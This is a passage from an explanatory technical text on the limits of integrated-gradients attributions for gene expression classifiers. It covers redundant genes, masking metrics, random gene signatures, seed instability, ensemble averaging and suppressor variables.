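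The opposite error is also possible. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a thought experiment about detecting fractures, in which one method highlights the bones and another highlights the letters marking the left or right side of the image. A radiologist would find the first method more convincing, but if the network relied on the letters, only the second would show that.

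## Redundant genes: sufficient but not necessary

Comparing a marker list with published biology or expert markings cannot show which equally informative genes the list leaves out. Gene expression data may contain many such genes, because so many genes are correlated.

### Two genes with equal values

Suppose genes $a$ and $b$ have the same activity as each other in every tumour, and the severity of the disease equals that shared activity. Three models then predict severity perfectly:

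$$F_1 = a, \qquad F_2 = b, \qquad F_3 = \frac{a + b}{2}.$$

Each model's output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. IG gives the genes scores of $(1, 0)$ in the first model, $(0, 1)$ in the second and $(1/2, 1/2)$ in the third. Each pair of scores correctly describes its model, but a researcher who happened to train the first would report $a$ as a marker and leave out $b$.

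Implementation invariance does not help, because the models differ on other inputs, such as $(1, 0)$, where they return 1, 0 and 1/2. No tumour has those gene values, so testing the models on more tumours of the same kind would never distinguish them. Symmetry preservation doesn't help either, since swapping the two genes changes the output of $F_1$ and $F_2$.

The scores can also be large and opposite in sign. The model $100a - 99b$ makes the same predictions on these tumours, and IG gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 100 and −99. A ranking by absolute score could put both genes above every other gene, and a reader might conclude that $b$ protects against the disease.

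The training procedure determines which of these models a researcher gets. A penalty on squared weights favours $F_3$, because two weights of 1/2 have a smaller sum of squares than weights of 1 and 0. Without a penalty, gradient descent on a linear model changes both weights equally at every step because the two inputs are identical, so the difference between the weights keeps its random starting value. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and $a$ ranks first only because its weight started higher.

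The gradients of two classifiers can differ even more if only their predicted classes have to match. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows that two deep models can assign the same class to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere.

### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

Masking a gene means replacing its value with a baseline value. A set of genes is sufficient for a model's prediction if the model still makes that prediction after all the other genes are masked, and necessary if the model no longer makes it after the set itself is masked.

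Suppose a model predicts a disease whenever at least two of five genes are active, and all five are active in a patient. Any two of the genes are sufficient for the prediction, so a list of two would explain it in one sense. But those two aren't necessary, because masking them leaves three active genes and the prediction doesn't change. The analyst has to mask four genes to change it.

Bontonou and colleagues measured both properties on the TCGA data described earlier, which covers 33 types of cancer and 16,335 genes. They trained a logistic regression and a small multilayer network, and computed IG with a baseline of zeros. For each sample, they masked the genes one by one in order of their scores and recorded how far the probability of the class fell.

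If $\tilde{x}_m$ is the sample with $m$ of its $n$ genes masked, the prediction gap is

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \max\big(f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_m),\, 0\big).$$

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) masks the highest-scoring genes first. It is close to 1 if the prediction collapses almost immediately. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) masks the lowest-scoring genes first. It is close to 0 if the prediction holds until only a few genes remain unmasked.

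The names come from *OpenXAI* (2022), a set of tools for evaluating explanations, which perturbs features instead of setting them to a baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the original metrics count both rises and falls in the prediction, whereas the formula above counts only falls.

### How many genes a prediction needs

Bontonou and colleagues report that the 49 highest-scoring genes are enough to preserve a prediction of the logistic regression, but that harming the prediction requires removing 817 genes. The 49 genes are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

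These counts come from multiplying the metrics by the number of genes, and the metrics appear to have been rounded first. A PGU of 0.003 gives 49 genes, and a PGI of 0.95 leaves 5% of the genes, or 817. The table on Bontonou and colleagues' poster of the same study lists a PGU of 0.0035 and a PGI of 0.9570, which give about 57 and 702 genes. The conclusion is the same with either pair of values.

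The conversion also assumes that the probability drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. If it fell steadily while the analyst masked the first 1,404 genes, the PGI would be the same as for a sudden drop after 702. The counts are therefore rough averages, and a given tumour may have no sharp threshold.

The result is less clear for the multilayer network. In Bontonou, Arbona and colleagues (2023), *Exploring Explainability and its Limits in Machine Learning in Gene Expression Models*, the group trained each model ten times from different starting points. Converting the metrics from both studies in the same way gives these approximate numbers of genes:

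| Model | Genes that suffice | Genes masked before the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, first study | 57 | 702 |
| Logistic regression, ten runs | 114 | 653 |
| Multilayer network, first study | 322 | 707 |
| Multilayer network, ten runs | 784 | 637 |

In the last row, the sufficient set (784 genes) is larger than the number of genes whose removal does harm (637). Masking the sufficient set would therefore destroy the prediction, so for this network the set is also necessary. The difference between 784 and 637 may not mean much, because the PGU varied a lot between the ten runs, with a standard deviation equivalent to about 280 genes. But the finding that a sufficient set is far from necessary is secure only for the logistic regression, at least for lists made separately for each sample.

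The multilayer network also showed redundancy when all the samples shared one ranking. The top 2,810 genes were sufficient, but the predictions got worse only after 6,697 were masked. A shared list has to be longer because it must contain genes for all 33 cancers.

The group found similar redundancy in a simpler task, telling breast tumours from healthy tissue. *Expliquer la classification d'expression de gènes par la méthode des gradients intégrés* (Bontonou, Arbona and colleagues, 2023) used 58,274 features, with the average healthy sample as the baseline. About 524 features were enough to support the prediction for a sample, and masking 757 made it fail.

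### Why random genes work

Bontonou and colleagues also found that about 800 random genes were enough to classify the 33 cancers well, even when they excluded the top-ranked genes from the draw. In a later comparison of gene selection methods, the same group also found that many lower-ranked genes could classify about as well.

Many genes that are individually weak predictors can together distinguish cancers accurately. Suppose a gene's average activity differs between two equally common cancers by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A classifier that used this gene alone would be wrong 48% of the time. With 800 such genes, the best classifier would be wrong only 8% of the time if their values were normally distributed and independent within each cancer. Real genes are correlated, which reduces the benefit, but many differ between cancers by far more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

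The task also makes redundancy likely. Tumours from different organs retain much of the gene activity of their original tissue, so thousands of genes can help to tell them apart. If the task were to distinguish two subtypes of one cancer, there might be far fewer genes that could substitute for one another.

The logistic regression also typically keeps its predictions when most genes are masked in a random order. In the ten-run study, Bontonou and colleagues found an average prediction gap of 3.1%, so predictions typically held until about 500 random genes remained. For the multilayer network the gap was 23.2%, or about 3,800 genes. The network may respond unpredictably to such unnatural profiles, so its larger gap does not show that it needs more information.

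### Simulated pathways

Nobody has a complete list of the genes that distinguish real tumours, so Bontonou and colleagues simulated data in which they knew these genes. They adapted latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model of documents in which each document mixes several subjects and each subject has its own typical words. In their version, samples replace documents, pathways replace subjects, and sequencing reads (counted fragments of RNA) replace words.

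The simulation generates a sample as follows:

1. Each pathway gets a fixed set of proportions for its genes. One pathway might produce 70% of its reads from gene $a$ and 30% from gene $b$.
2. Each class has its own typical mixture of active pathways. A new sample draws its proportions at random around that mixture, so two tumours of the same class are similar but not identical.
3. For each read, the computer first draws a pathway according to the sample's proportions, then a gene according to the pathway's proportions.
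4. The number of reads drawn for each gene becomes its expression value.

If 60% of a sample's reads come from the pathway in step 1, and no other pathway contains gene $a$, about 42% of all the sample's reads will come from that gene.

The team generated 9,900 samples from 33 classes, with 15,000 genes. In one dataset, the genes belonged to 1,500 separate pathways, with an average of ten genes each. In the other, there were 3,000 pathways, and a gene could belong to several. The models classified at least 99.5% of samples correctly in both datasets.

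The team then measured feature agreement. For a class with 370 truly informative genes, this is the share of them that appear among the 370 highest-scoring genes. Feature agreement for the logistic regression was 72% with separate pathways and 43% with overlapping ones. The multilayer network did only slightly better, with 76% and 45%. A random choice of 370 genes would include about 2.5% of the informative ones, so IG did far better than chance, but it missed more than half of them when pathways overlapped.

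The prediction gaps did not reflect this. On the overlapping pathways, the logistic regression had a PGI of 0.988 and a PGU of 0.0007, both nearly perfect. About ten genes were enough for a prediction, so the model could classify almost every sample correctly without relying on most of the informative genes. A ranking can therefore score very well on masking tests and still be a poor list of the genes that differ between classes.

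### Spreading scores over correlated genes

Bontonou and colleagues next spread the IG scores over a graph that links correlated genes, so that each gene received part of its neighbours' scores. For the logistic regression, feature agreement rose from 72% to 100% with separate pathways and from 43% to 96% with overlapping ones. For the multilayer network, it reached 100% in both cases.

Suppose seven of the ten genes in an active pathway score 0.3 and the other three score 0. Averaging over the pathway gives all ten a score of 0.21. An irrelevant gene that scored 0.1 by chance, in a pathway whose other nine genes score 0, drops to 0.01. All ten informative genes now rank above it, including the three that had ranked below it.

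Much of this gain comes from the design of the simulation, in which the same pathways determine which genes are informative and which are correlated. If a class activates a pathway, all the pathway's genes count as correct answers. These genes also tend to be neighbours in the graph, so spreading the scores moves credit from one correct answer to another.

In a tumour, genes can be correlated for other reasons, such as the share of immune cells in the sample or the way a hospital stored the tissue. If only one gene in a group of ten drives the disease, spreading the scores evenly gives the other nine the same score as the driver. Michiels and colleagues used a simulation in which this would matter, because a backbone of transcription factors controls many downstream genes and methods are scored on finding the backbone. A downstream gene may closely follow its regulator but is not a driver.

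Chen and colleagues' leukaemia experiment, described earlier, is more encouraging. Sharing credit helped even though the randomly chosen causal genes did not form pathways. But their model was sparse, and sharing credit may help less when a model already uses many genes from each correlated group.

Part of the improvement in Bontonou and colleagues' simulation may also come from reducing noise rather than correcting for redundancy. The reads are random draws, so an informative gene can have a value close to the baseline in one sample. IG then gives it a score near zero, even if the model has a large weight for it. Its neighbours' scores can make up for this, but so can its own scores in other samples.

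The group's later experiments support this explanation. Bontonou and colleagues simulated 50,000 genes and a class whose samples all activated the same pathways. Without using a graph, they found 80% of the true genes from single samples and 100% after averaging the scores over the class. When the class contained three or five hidden subclasses, averaging found 95% and 91%, respectively. Averaging probably works less well there because a gene that matters in one subclass scores low in the others.

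The ten-run study also reports nearly 100% agreement after averaging over the whole dataset, but chance could account for much of this. With 370 informative genes in each of 33 classes, up to 12,210 of the 15,000 genes could count as correct, in which case about 81% of a random list of genes would be correct.

Spreading credit is a drawback if the aim is to describe the model. For $F_1 = a$, sharing the score equally gives $b$ a score of 1/2 although the model ignores it, which violates sensitivity (b). Chen and colleagues tested the effect with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by a method that credits only those the model uses than by one that shares credit among correlated features.

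### Pathways, cascades and single drivers

How well IG finds the true genes also depends on how the signal is distributed among them. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks on simulated data with known true genes. The networks classified the test data perfectly.

When a whole pathway was active, 72% of IG's total absolute attribution fell on the true genes, compared with 46% for the plain gradient. In a cascade, where activity increased from one gene to the next, the figures were 78% and 50%. But when a single gene determined the class, the gradient always ranked it first, whereas IG did so only 70% of the time. The choice of method might therefore depend on whether a researcher is looking for a single driver gene or an active pathway.

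Higgins and colleagues then trained a network on TCGA breast cancer data and a map of protein interactions, and examined the IG scores of four well-known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. Each had an average score of 0, while the genes directly connected to it scored higher than those further away. The researchers compare this pattern to the eye of a storm.

The zeros do not show that the network ignored the four genes. The plain gradient gave TP53 and ESR1 clearly nonzero scores, so the output was sensitive to them. IG would still score them 0 if their input values equalled the baseline. In any case, a conventional list of top genes would have omitted all four but included many of their neighbours.

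### Random signatures for breast cancer

Biologists faced a similar problem well before they used IG. In many studies, they showed that a signature (a set of genes whose combined activity reflects a biological process) predicted survival in cancer patients. They took this as evidence that the process matters in the disease.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning on 295 patients. They began with three signatures that had no plausible connection to breast cancer: one for the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, one for the location of skin cells on the body, and one from the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three were significantly associated with survival.

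They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the published signatures, 28 (60%) did not do significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, as did 26% of single genes.

Venet and colleagues traced most of this to cell division. They took the 131 genes whose activity in normal tissue most closely followed PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, and used their median activity as an index of proliferation. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index, so a random set was almost certain to contain some of them. After they adjusted for the index, most signatures lost nearly all of their association with survival.

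They stress that this does not show that proliferation drives the disease. It also does not make the signatures useless to doctors, since a test can predict survival accurately without showing why some patients live longer.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own signature, objects that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It argues that a random signature that works in one group will fail in others. This criticism is fair for the three examples but less so for the general result, because Venet and colleagues repeated their main analysis on a second group. In that group, 52% of 1,890 gene sets from all areas of biomedicine predicted survival, and most of the 47 published signatures again failed to beat the best 5% of random sets.

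*Association between expression of random gene sets and survival* (Shimoni, 2018) extended the test to 34 TCGA datasets. In 17 of them, random sets of 64 genes predicted survival more often than expected by chance. In breast cancer, 21% of the sets predicted survival, and in one type of brain tumour, 80% did. Many sets that worked in one half of a dataset also worked in the other. For bladder cancer, 12% of sets worked in both halves, compared with about 8% expected if the halves were unrelated.

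Adjusting for proliferation removed the effect in only two of the 17 datasets. Shimoni suggests that hidden subtypes explain much of the rest. If a dataset contains two subtypes with different survival, and thousands of genes differ between them, almost any set of genes can separate the subtypes and so predict survival. Grouping similar patients together removed the effect in 65 of 106 groups, compared with 32 for random groups of the same sizes. Smaller groups make any effect harder to detect, but this accounts for only part of the improvement.

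Later studies found the same in other cancers. *Limitations of Explainability for Established Prognostic Biomarkers of Prostate Cancer* examined 32 published prostate cancer signatures. For each, it found random gene sets that predicted progression as well or better, after excluding genes biologically similar to those in the signature. In *The limits of molecular signatures for pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma subtyping*, some random sets matched or beat published ones at classifying subtypes.

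These studies predicted survival, progression or subtype, whereas Bontonou and colleagues classified types of cancer, but the explanation is similar. A few broad differences between tumours affect a large share of all genes. If a classifier works well with the top 50 genes on a marker list, that is therefore weak evidence for those particular genes. A better test is whether the classifier works clearly better with those genes than with random sets of 50.

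### Scoring groups of genes

One way to handle redundancy is to report a single score for a group of correlated genes instead of one for each gene. In the example with equal genes, the IG scores of $a$ and $b$ add up to 1 for all three models and for $100a - 99b$.

This holds more generally. Let $c$ stand for all the other genes, and let $g(t, c) = F(t, t, c)$ be the model's output when $a$ and $b$ both have the value $t$. By the chain rule,

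$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial b}.$$

If the two genes are equal in both the baseline and the input, they stay equal along the straight line from baseline to input, so their IG scores add up to the score of $t$ in $g$. Any two models that agree whenever $a = b$ have the same $g$, so the pair's total score is the same in both models, even if it is split differently between the genes. If the genes are strongly correlated but not equal, the total can differ between models.

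*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) argues that biologists often want to know which groups of genes carry a signal, not only which single gene would improve a prediction that already uses all the others. If the genes are perfectly redundant, no single gene would improve it. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, also propose scoring a set of correlated features as a single unit. Their method measures how features and outputs vary together and does not use gradients.

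Choosing the groups is difficult. Clustering genes by correlation requires a threshold, and a low one can merge most of the genome into a few enormous clusters. Larger groups also tend to have larger totals because they have more members. Groups taken from databases of known pathways have biological names, but they overlap. If a gene with a score of 0.6 belongs to three pathways, it adds 0.6 to each, and the pathway scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

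Readers can also infer more from a pathway's name than the data support. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, studied 15 neural networks with known pathways built into their structure or inputs. They replaced the pathways with random groupings that kept the same share of connections. None of the original networks performed significantly better than its randomised version, and three performed worse.

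The randomised networks also identified similar markers. In one case, 21 of the original network's top 100 features had known links to tumours, compared with 20 for the randomised one. So a network can predict well and rank familiar cancer genes highly even if its "pathways" are meaningless. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) found a related problem in a network trained on patients' mutations, where biases in existing biological knowledge influenced which internal units appeared important.

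These results concern networks with pathways built in. Adding up IG scores by pathway after training an ordinary network avoids that problem, because the gene scores do not depend on the database. But the researcher still has to show that the named pathway explains the total better than other groupings would. One way is to compare it with random groups of the same size whose genes are about as correlated with each other.

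How much a group score helps depends on its use. For a diagnostic test, interchangeable genes are an advantage, since a laboratory can choose whichever it measures most reliably. Someone looking for a cause still has to separate the effects of the genes in the group. If the genes' activity always rises and falls together in patients, separating their effects requires an experiment that changes one gene while holding the others fixed.

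## Whether retrained models and other methods choose the same genes

When two genes carry the same information, a model's random starting weights can determine which one IG ranks higher. To see how much this matters for real tumours, researchers can retrain the model from new starting weights and compare the top genes. They can also check whether another kind of model or a statistical test selects the same genes.

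### Five datasets and ten training runs

Bontonou and colleagues made both comparisons in their study of gene rankings, using five sets of RNA measurements. The last column of this table gives the range of balanced accuracy across their models. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that a model classifies correctly, averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Task | Samples | Genes | Balanced accuracy |
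|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 cancers | Identify the type of cancer | 9,853 | 15,401 | 92–95% |
| TCGA breast | Tumour or surrounding healthy tissue | 1,210 | 13,946 | 98–100% |
| Breast subtypes | Identify one of five subtypes | 916 | 13,896 | 87–92% |
| Combined breast | Tumour or healthy, from several projects | 1,384 | 14,373 | 98–100% |
| Mixed tissues | Tumour or healthy, many organs | 17,600 | 14,368 | 99–100% |

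They trained five kinds of model on 60% of the samples and tested them on the rest:

- a sparse logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights that sets most of them to exactly zero;
- a dense logistic regression, with a penalty on the squared weights that keeps them small but rarely zero;
- a multilayer network with one or two layers;
- a graph network, which also receives a map of correlated genes;
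- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

XGBoost gives the same result every time. The team trained each of the other models ten times with different random seeds.

The IG baseline was the average of all training samples for the 33 cancers and the average of the normal samples for the other datasets. To get one ranking per run, the team took absolute scores from correctly classified training samples, rescaled them so that every sample counted equally, and averaged them within each class and then across classes.

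### How far the top genes agree

Two random lists of 100 genes out of 14,373 would share fewer than one gene on average. The logistic regressions shared more than 92% of their top 100 genes between runs in all five datasets. This is close to what theory predicts, because logistic regression with either penalty has a single best solution. The runs differ only because the computer rounds numbers and stops training after a limited number of steps.

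The multilayer network and the graph network can each reach different solutions when retrained, and their gene lists were less stable on the combined breast data. Their accuracy barely reflected this instability. The multilayer network's balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between runs.

Bontonou and colleagues also compared the models with statistical methods that need no classifier. The standard tools DESeq2 and EdgeR test each gene for a difference in RNA counts between classes. Mutual information measures how much knowing a gene's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. The multilayer network and the logistic regressions tended to choose similar genes, but their lists differed greatly from those of the statistical methods, especially outside the combined breast data.

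Even for a single logistic regression, ranking genes by weight and ranking them by IG gave different lists, especially for the dense version. A likely reason is that a dense model has thousands of small weights of similar size, so each gene's distance from the baseline strongly affects its IG rank. A sparse model has only a few hundred nonzero weights on the combined breast data, so the top genes in both rankings must come from that smaller set.

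Different models often agreed more when the team ranked the logistic regression's genes by IG instead of by weight. Some of this agreement probably comes from IG itself, because a gene's distance from the baseline is the same for every model. If gene $a$ is 3 standard deviations from the healthy average in a tumour and gene $b$ is 0.5, then $a$ outranks $b$ in any model whose average gradient for $b$ is less than six times its average gradient for $a$.

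Lists of different genes could still involve the same biological processes, so the team ran an enrichment analysis on each method's top 100 genes. Several methods' genes were enriched for categories related to breast cancer, and DESeq2 agreed well with EdgeR. Overall, though, the categories overlapped little, most strikingly for the 33 cancers.

### Training on the lowest-ranked genes

Bontonou and colleagues repeated the masking tests of their 2023 study on the new models. On the combined breast data, the sparse logistic regression needed only its top 70 or so genes to keep its predictions. The multilayer network needed about 1,400, the graph network 2,700 and the dense logistic regression 3,600. Masking the genes each model needed disturbed the predictions of all but the multilayer network.

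Masking tests a model that has already learned to rely on particular genes. The team also trained new models on small sets of genes to see which genes contain enough information to train a model. On the combined breast data, every model except the graph network reached its best accuracy with only the top ten genes. The graph network needed 100, which the team attributes to its map being damaged when genes are removed. For the breast subtypes, 500 genes were enough for all the models.

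The team then trained models on genes from the bottom of the rankings. On the combined breast data, the 100 lowest-ranked genes were enough to reach the best balanced accuracy. For the breast subtypes, low-ranked genes did only slightly worse than the same number of top genes. Randomly chosen genes fell in between.

A low rank in the sparse logistic regression can mean little. On the combined breast data, the model gives about 14,170 genes a weight of zero, so they all tie for last place. Its 100 "lowest-ranked" genes are an arbitrary selection from these, yet a new model can learn the task from them.

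A Welch t-test, which compares a gene's average activity in two classes, helps explain this. About 90% of the genes differed significantly between breast tumours and healthy tissue after correction for the number of tests. Many of these differences may be small, because with this many samples a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations gives a p-value of 0.05 before correction. But a classifier can combine small differences, as it can with random genes.

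Some of them may also reflect differences between GTEx, which supplied healthy tissue, and TCGA, which supplied the adult tumours. The same software processed all the measurements, but this does not remove differences in how the two projects collected tissue.

IG was not the best way to choose a small set of genes either. A multilayer network did better when trained on genes chosen by DESeq2 or mutual information than on genes chosen by applying IG to the original multilayer network. Bontonou and colleagues suggest that the original network reaches perfect training accuracy so quickly that it does not have to rely on the genes that differ most between classes. The IG ranking also describes a network that receives all 14,373 genes. A gene that is useful there because it adds a little to what thousands of others provide may be much less useful in a set of ten.

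### Comparison with a t-test

The team next compared each ranking with the t-statistic, which is large when a gene's averages in the two classes are far apart relative to their uncertainty. On the combined breast data, the rank correlation was about 0.9 for DESeq2, EdgeR and mutual information, and about 0.45 for the logistic regressions and the multilayer network.

The correlation of 0.9 is unsurprising, since all these statistical methods compare classes one gene at a time. They measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is not independent evidence that their top genes matter in the disease. A classifier's choice of genes can reasonably differ from the t-statistic's, because once the classifier uses one gene from a correlated group, the others add little information, however much they differ between classes.

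On the mixed tissues, the models' correlations with the t-statistic were lower. The graph network's top 100 genes had t-statistics much like those of randomly chosen genes, although its balanced accuracy was 99.4%. Bontonou and colleagues consider this a serious reason to doubt that the network's gene ranking can be interpreted biologically.

The graph network's design may explain its choice of genes. Each layer mixes a gene's value with those of its neighbours on the map, so a gene's score can depend on its position there as well as on its own activity. The network might also have found genes that are informative only in combination, which a t-test would miss. But the task does not seem to require such combinations, because the logistic regressions reached 99.5% on the same data, and their logit is a plain weighted sum of the genes.

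### Images and heart recordings

Variation between training runs is not peculiar to gene expression. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each of several image classifiers from different random starts. For each image they computed every pixel's average score over the copies, $\mu$, and its standard deviation, $\sigma$. They then compared the overall size of the two:

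$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert} .$$

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 1 means that the part of the scores that varies between copies is larger than the part the copies share. For IG, the ratio was between 0.58 and 0.74 in all six combinations of dataset and network. If the noise is independent between copies, the scores from two copies have an expected cosine similarity of roughly $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2)$, which is 0.25 to 0.36 here.

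Random starting weights were only part of the cause. In a test with plain gradients, Woerl and colleagues gave all copies the same starting weights, so that only the random choices during training differed, such as the order of the images. The ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. In other tests, deeper networks had noisier gradients and wider networks had less noisy ones. Simple networks without nonlinear units were by far the most consistent, which fits the stable lists of the logistic regressions.

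The electrocardiogram study *Signal or noise?* trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses and compared 12 attribution methods. For most methods, the average correlation between runs was between 0.41 and 0.65. At a correlation of 0.5, the scores from one run account for only a quarter of the variance in the scores from another. The study smoothed the scores over time before comparing them, which probably made them more alike.

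It also compared the methods with each other on the same network. Correlations among methods that use a baseline, including IG, ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. Correlations between different families of methods were all low. The families measure different things, so this does not mean that all but one must be wrong.

Researchers cannot settle such disagreements by always using the method that scores best on benchmarks. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on photographs and ten sets of medical images, and found that the best one depended on the network and the type of image. The methods ranked differently even on two networks that had the same basic architecture but different training.

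### How much gene rankings vary elsewhere

Michiels and colleagues report more reproducible results for genes. They retrained their networks with different seeds and measured how much each gene's percentile rank varied. For IG, the median standard deviation was between 0.05 and 0.13, depending on the group of genes, whereas unrelated rankings would give about 0.28. The rankings are therefore far from random, but in a list of 15,000 genes, a standard deviation of 0.1 is 1,500 places. A different seed can still replace many of the top 100 genes unless the highest-ranked genes vary much less than the typical one.

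With very few samples, the choice of features can depend almost entirely on the random seed. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) ranked molecular measurements of heat-stressed corals by the size of a network's gradients. The overlap between features selected with different seeds was 0.00 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 is what random selection would give and 1 means identical sets. The paper used plain gradients rather than IG scores, but IG's averaging of gradients along a line cannot make up for a network that has learned little from 13 samples.

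The path from baseline to input may also add to the variation, since a straight line can pass through regions without any samples, where networks trained on the same data may disagree. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) used networks that take genetic variants as input to test a path through real people's data. Its measure of agreement between seeds rose from 0.52 with IG to 0.83 with the new path. Gradients on the new path were on average less than half as large as on the straight line, and varied far less from one step to the next.

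### Averaging over many networks

The main remedy is to train many networks and average their scores, which brings each gene's score close to its mean over all possible runs. Woerl and colleagues recommend this and note that averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks. Thirty networks raise the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold, and fifty about sevenfold. For IG on their images, thirty networks would bring the ratio to between 3.2 and 4.1. The average scores from two separate groups of thirty would then have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

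If the networks share a baseline, the average of their signed IG scores equals the IG scores of a model that averages their outputs. This follows from linearity, and it holds even if no single network uses the genes in those proportions.

Averaging can also recover genes that single networks leave out. In the earlier example of two genes with equal values, training leaves the difference between their weights at its random starting value. Over many runs, that difference averages to zero, so both genes get nearly the same score, and a list based on the average would include both.

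The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters, however. Suppose gene $a$ scores 0.3 for a patient in both of two networks, while gene $b$ scores 0.9 in one and −0.7 in the other. Averaging the signed scores gives 0.3 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, but averaging the absolute values gives 0.3 and 0.8, which ranks the unstable gene first. As with averaging over patients, adding more networks would not correct this. To remove the noise, an analyst has to average each patient's signed scores over the networks before taking absolute values. The schizophrenia study described earlier averaged absolute scores over 50 networks, so its ranking may favour connections whose scores vary a lot between runs.

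Several biological studies have used ensembles, which are groups of models trained for the same task. In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2023) explained an ensemble instead of a single model to look for gene expression patterns behind drug combinations that work better against acute myeloid leukaemia than the individual drugs do. *Interpretable deep generative ensemble learning for single-cell omics with Hydra* compared ensembles of 10, 25, 50 and 100 models on RNA from individual lung cells. The ensembles' feature scores were more stable than those of a single model, with no significant improvement beyond 25 models.

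Retraining takes little time for networks as small as those used on gene expression. Bontonou and colleagues report that the multilayer network took an average of 74 seconds to train on the 33 cancers, so training fifty would take about an hour.

### Why a stable list can still be wrong

Averaging removes only what differs between runs. Woerl and colleagues point out that the effects of the architecture and of settings such as the learning rate remain. Errors in the data and the effects of the baseline also remain if all the networks share them.

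A method with no random component gives the same result on every run, whether or not that result is correct. On the combined breast data, XGBoost uses the same 22 genes every time, although thousands of others also differ between tumours and healthy tissue. In the coral study, a t-test necessarily selected the same features for every seed, which does not show that those features respond to heat.

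Retraining on the same patients also cannot show how much the gene list depends on the choice of patients. Suppose a gene's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 from the randomness of training and 0.05 from the choice of patients. If the two are independent, a single network's score has a total standard deviation of 0.112. Averaging 25 networks lowers this to 0.054, but averaging 100 only lowers it to 0.051. This could be why the gains in the Hydra study levelled off, since that study measured stability between different subsets of the cells.

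*Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* measured this kind of stability by training each method on five overlapping groups of patients. Statistical and classical machine learning methods were generally much more stable than deep networks, but three deep networks chose their top-ranked biomarkers more consistently than any statistical or classical method did. Deep networks are therefore not always unstable. The test is fairly lenient, though, because any two training groups in standard five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their patients, while a group from a new hospital would share none.

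Esser-Skala and Fortelny show most directly that scores can be both reproducible and misleading. They studied P-NET, a network that distinguishes primary from metastatic prostate cancer. Its internal units stand for known genes and pathways, and it uses DeepLIFT to score them. They retrained it 50 times on data from 1,013 patients. Many scores stayed similar, but in two layers the unit that ranked first in the published network typically came second. In DTox, a similar network that predicts toxicity, the correlation between two runs' scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98 (an almost complete reversal).

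They then trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so any consistent difference between units' scores had to come from the network's structure. Some units still scored much higher than others in run after run. The same happened when they shuffled the diagnoses, although the networks then predicted new patients no better than chance. Units that many inputs can reach through the network's connections tended to score high regardless of the data.

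Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected these scores by subtracting each unit's average score with shuffled diagnoses from its average score with the real ones. Averaging over the 50 runs alone would have made the scores look more reliable without correcting them. After the subtraction, AR, the gene for the receptor through which male hormones drive prostate cancer, kept a clearly positive score, while TP53, a famous cancer gene with many known connections, fell below zero.

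They checked the correction by training the network separately on four kinds of cancer. Before the correction, the scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of the ranking came from the network rather than the disease. The correction lowered the correlations to between −0.02 and 0.47.

An ordinary network has no built-in map of pathways, but IG scores for its inputs can have a similar problem, because a gene whose value is far from its baseline in most patients tends to score higher in every run. Retraining with shuffled diagnoses, as in the Alzheimer's study described earlier, would help reveal this.

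## Features that score high without indicating disease

A gene can rank near the top in every training run even if, on its own, it doesn't help predict who has the disease. This can happen when a network uses the gene to remove noise from another gene. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose tissue samples wait for varying times before a laboratory freezes them, and that the wait changes the measured activity of two genes. Gene $A$ also responds to the disease, but gene $B$ does not. Relative to the healthy average, their activities are

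$$A = s + n, \qquad B = n,$$

where $s$ is 1 in patients and 0 in healthy people, and $n$ is the effect of the wait. This is an example of a batch effect, a difference in measurements that comes from how a laboratory handled the samples. If samples from patients and healthy people wait equally long on average, with the same spread, $B$ is independent of the disease.

The best model computes $A - B$, which equals $s$, and classifies everyone correctly. If $n$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and half the people are patients, $A$ alone classifies only 57% of them correctly, and $B$ alone does no better than chance.

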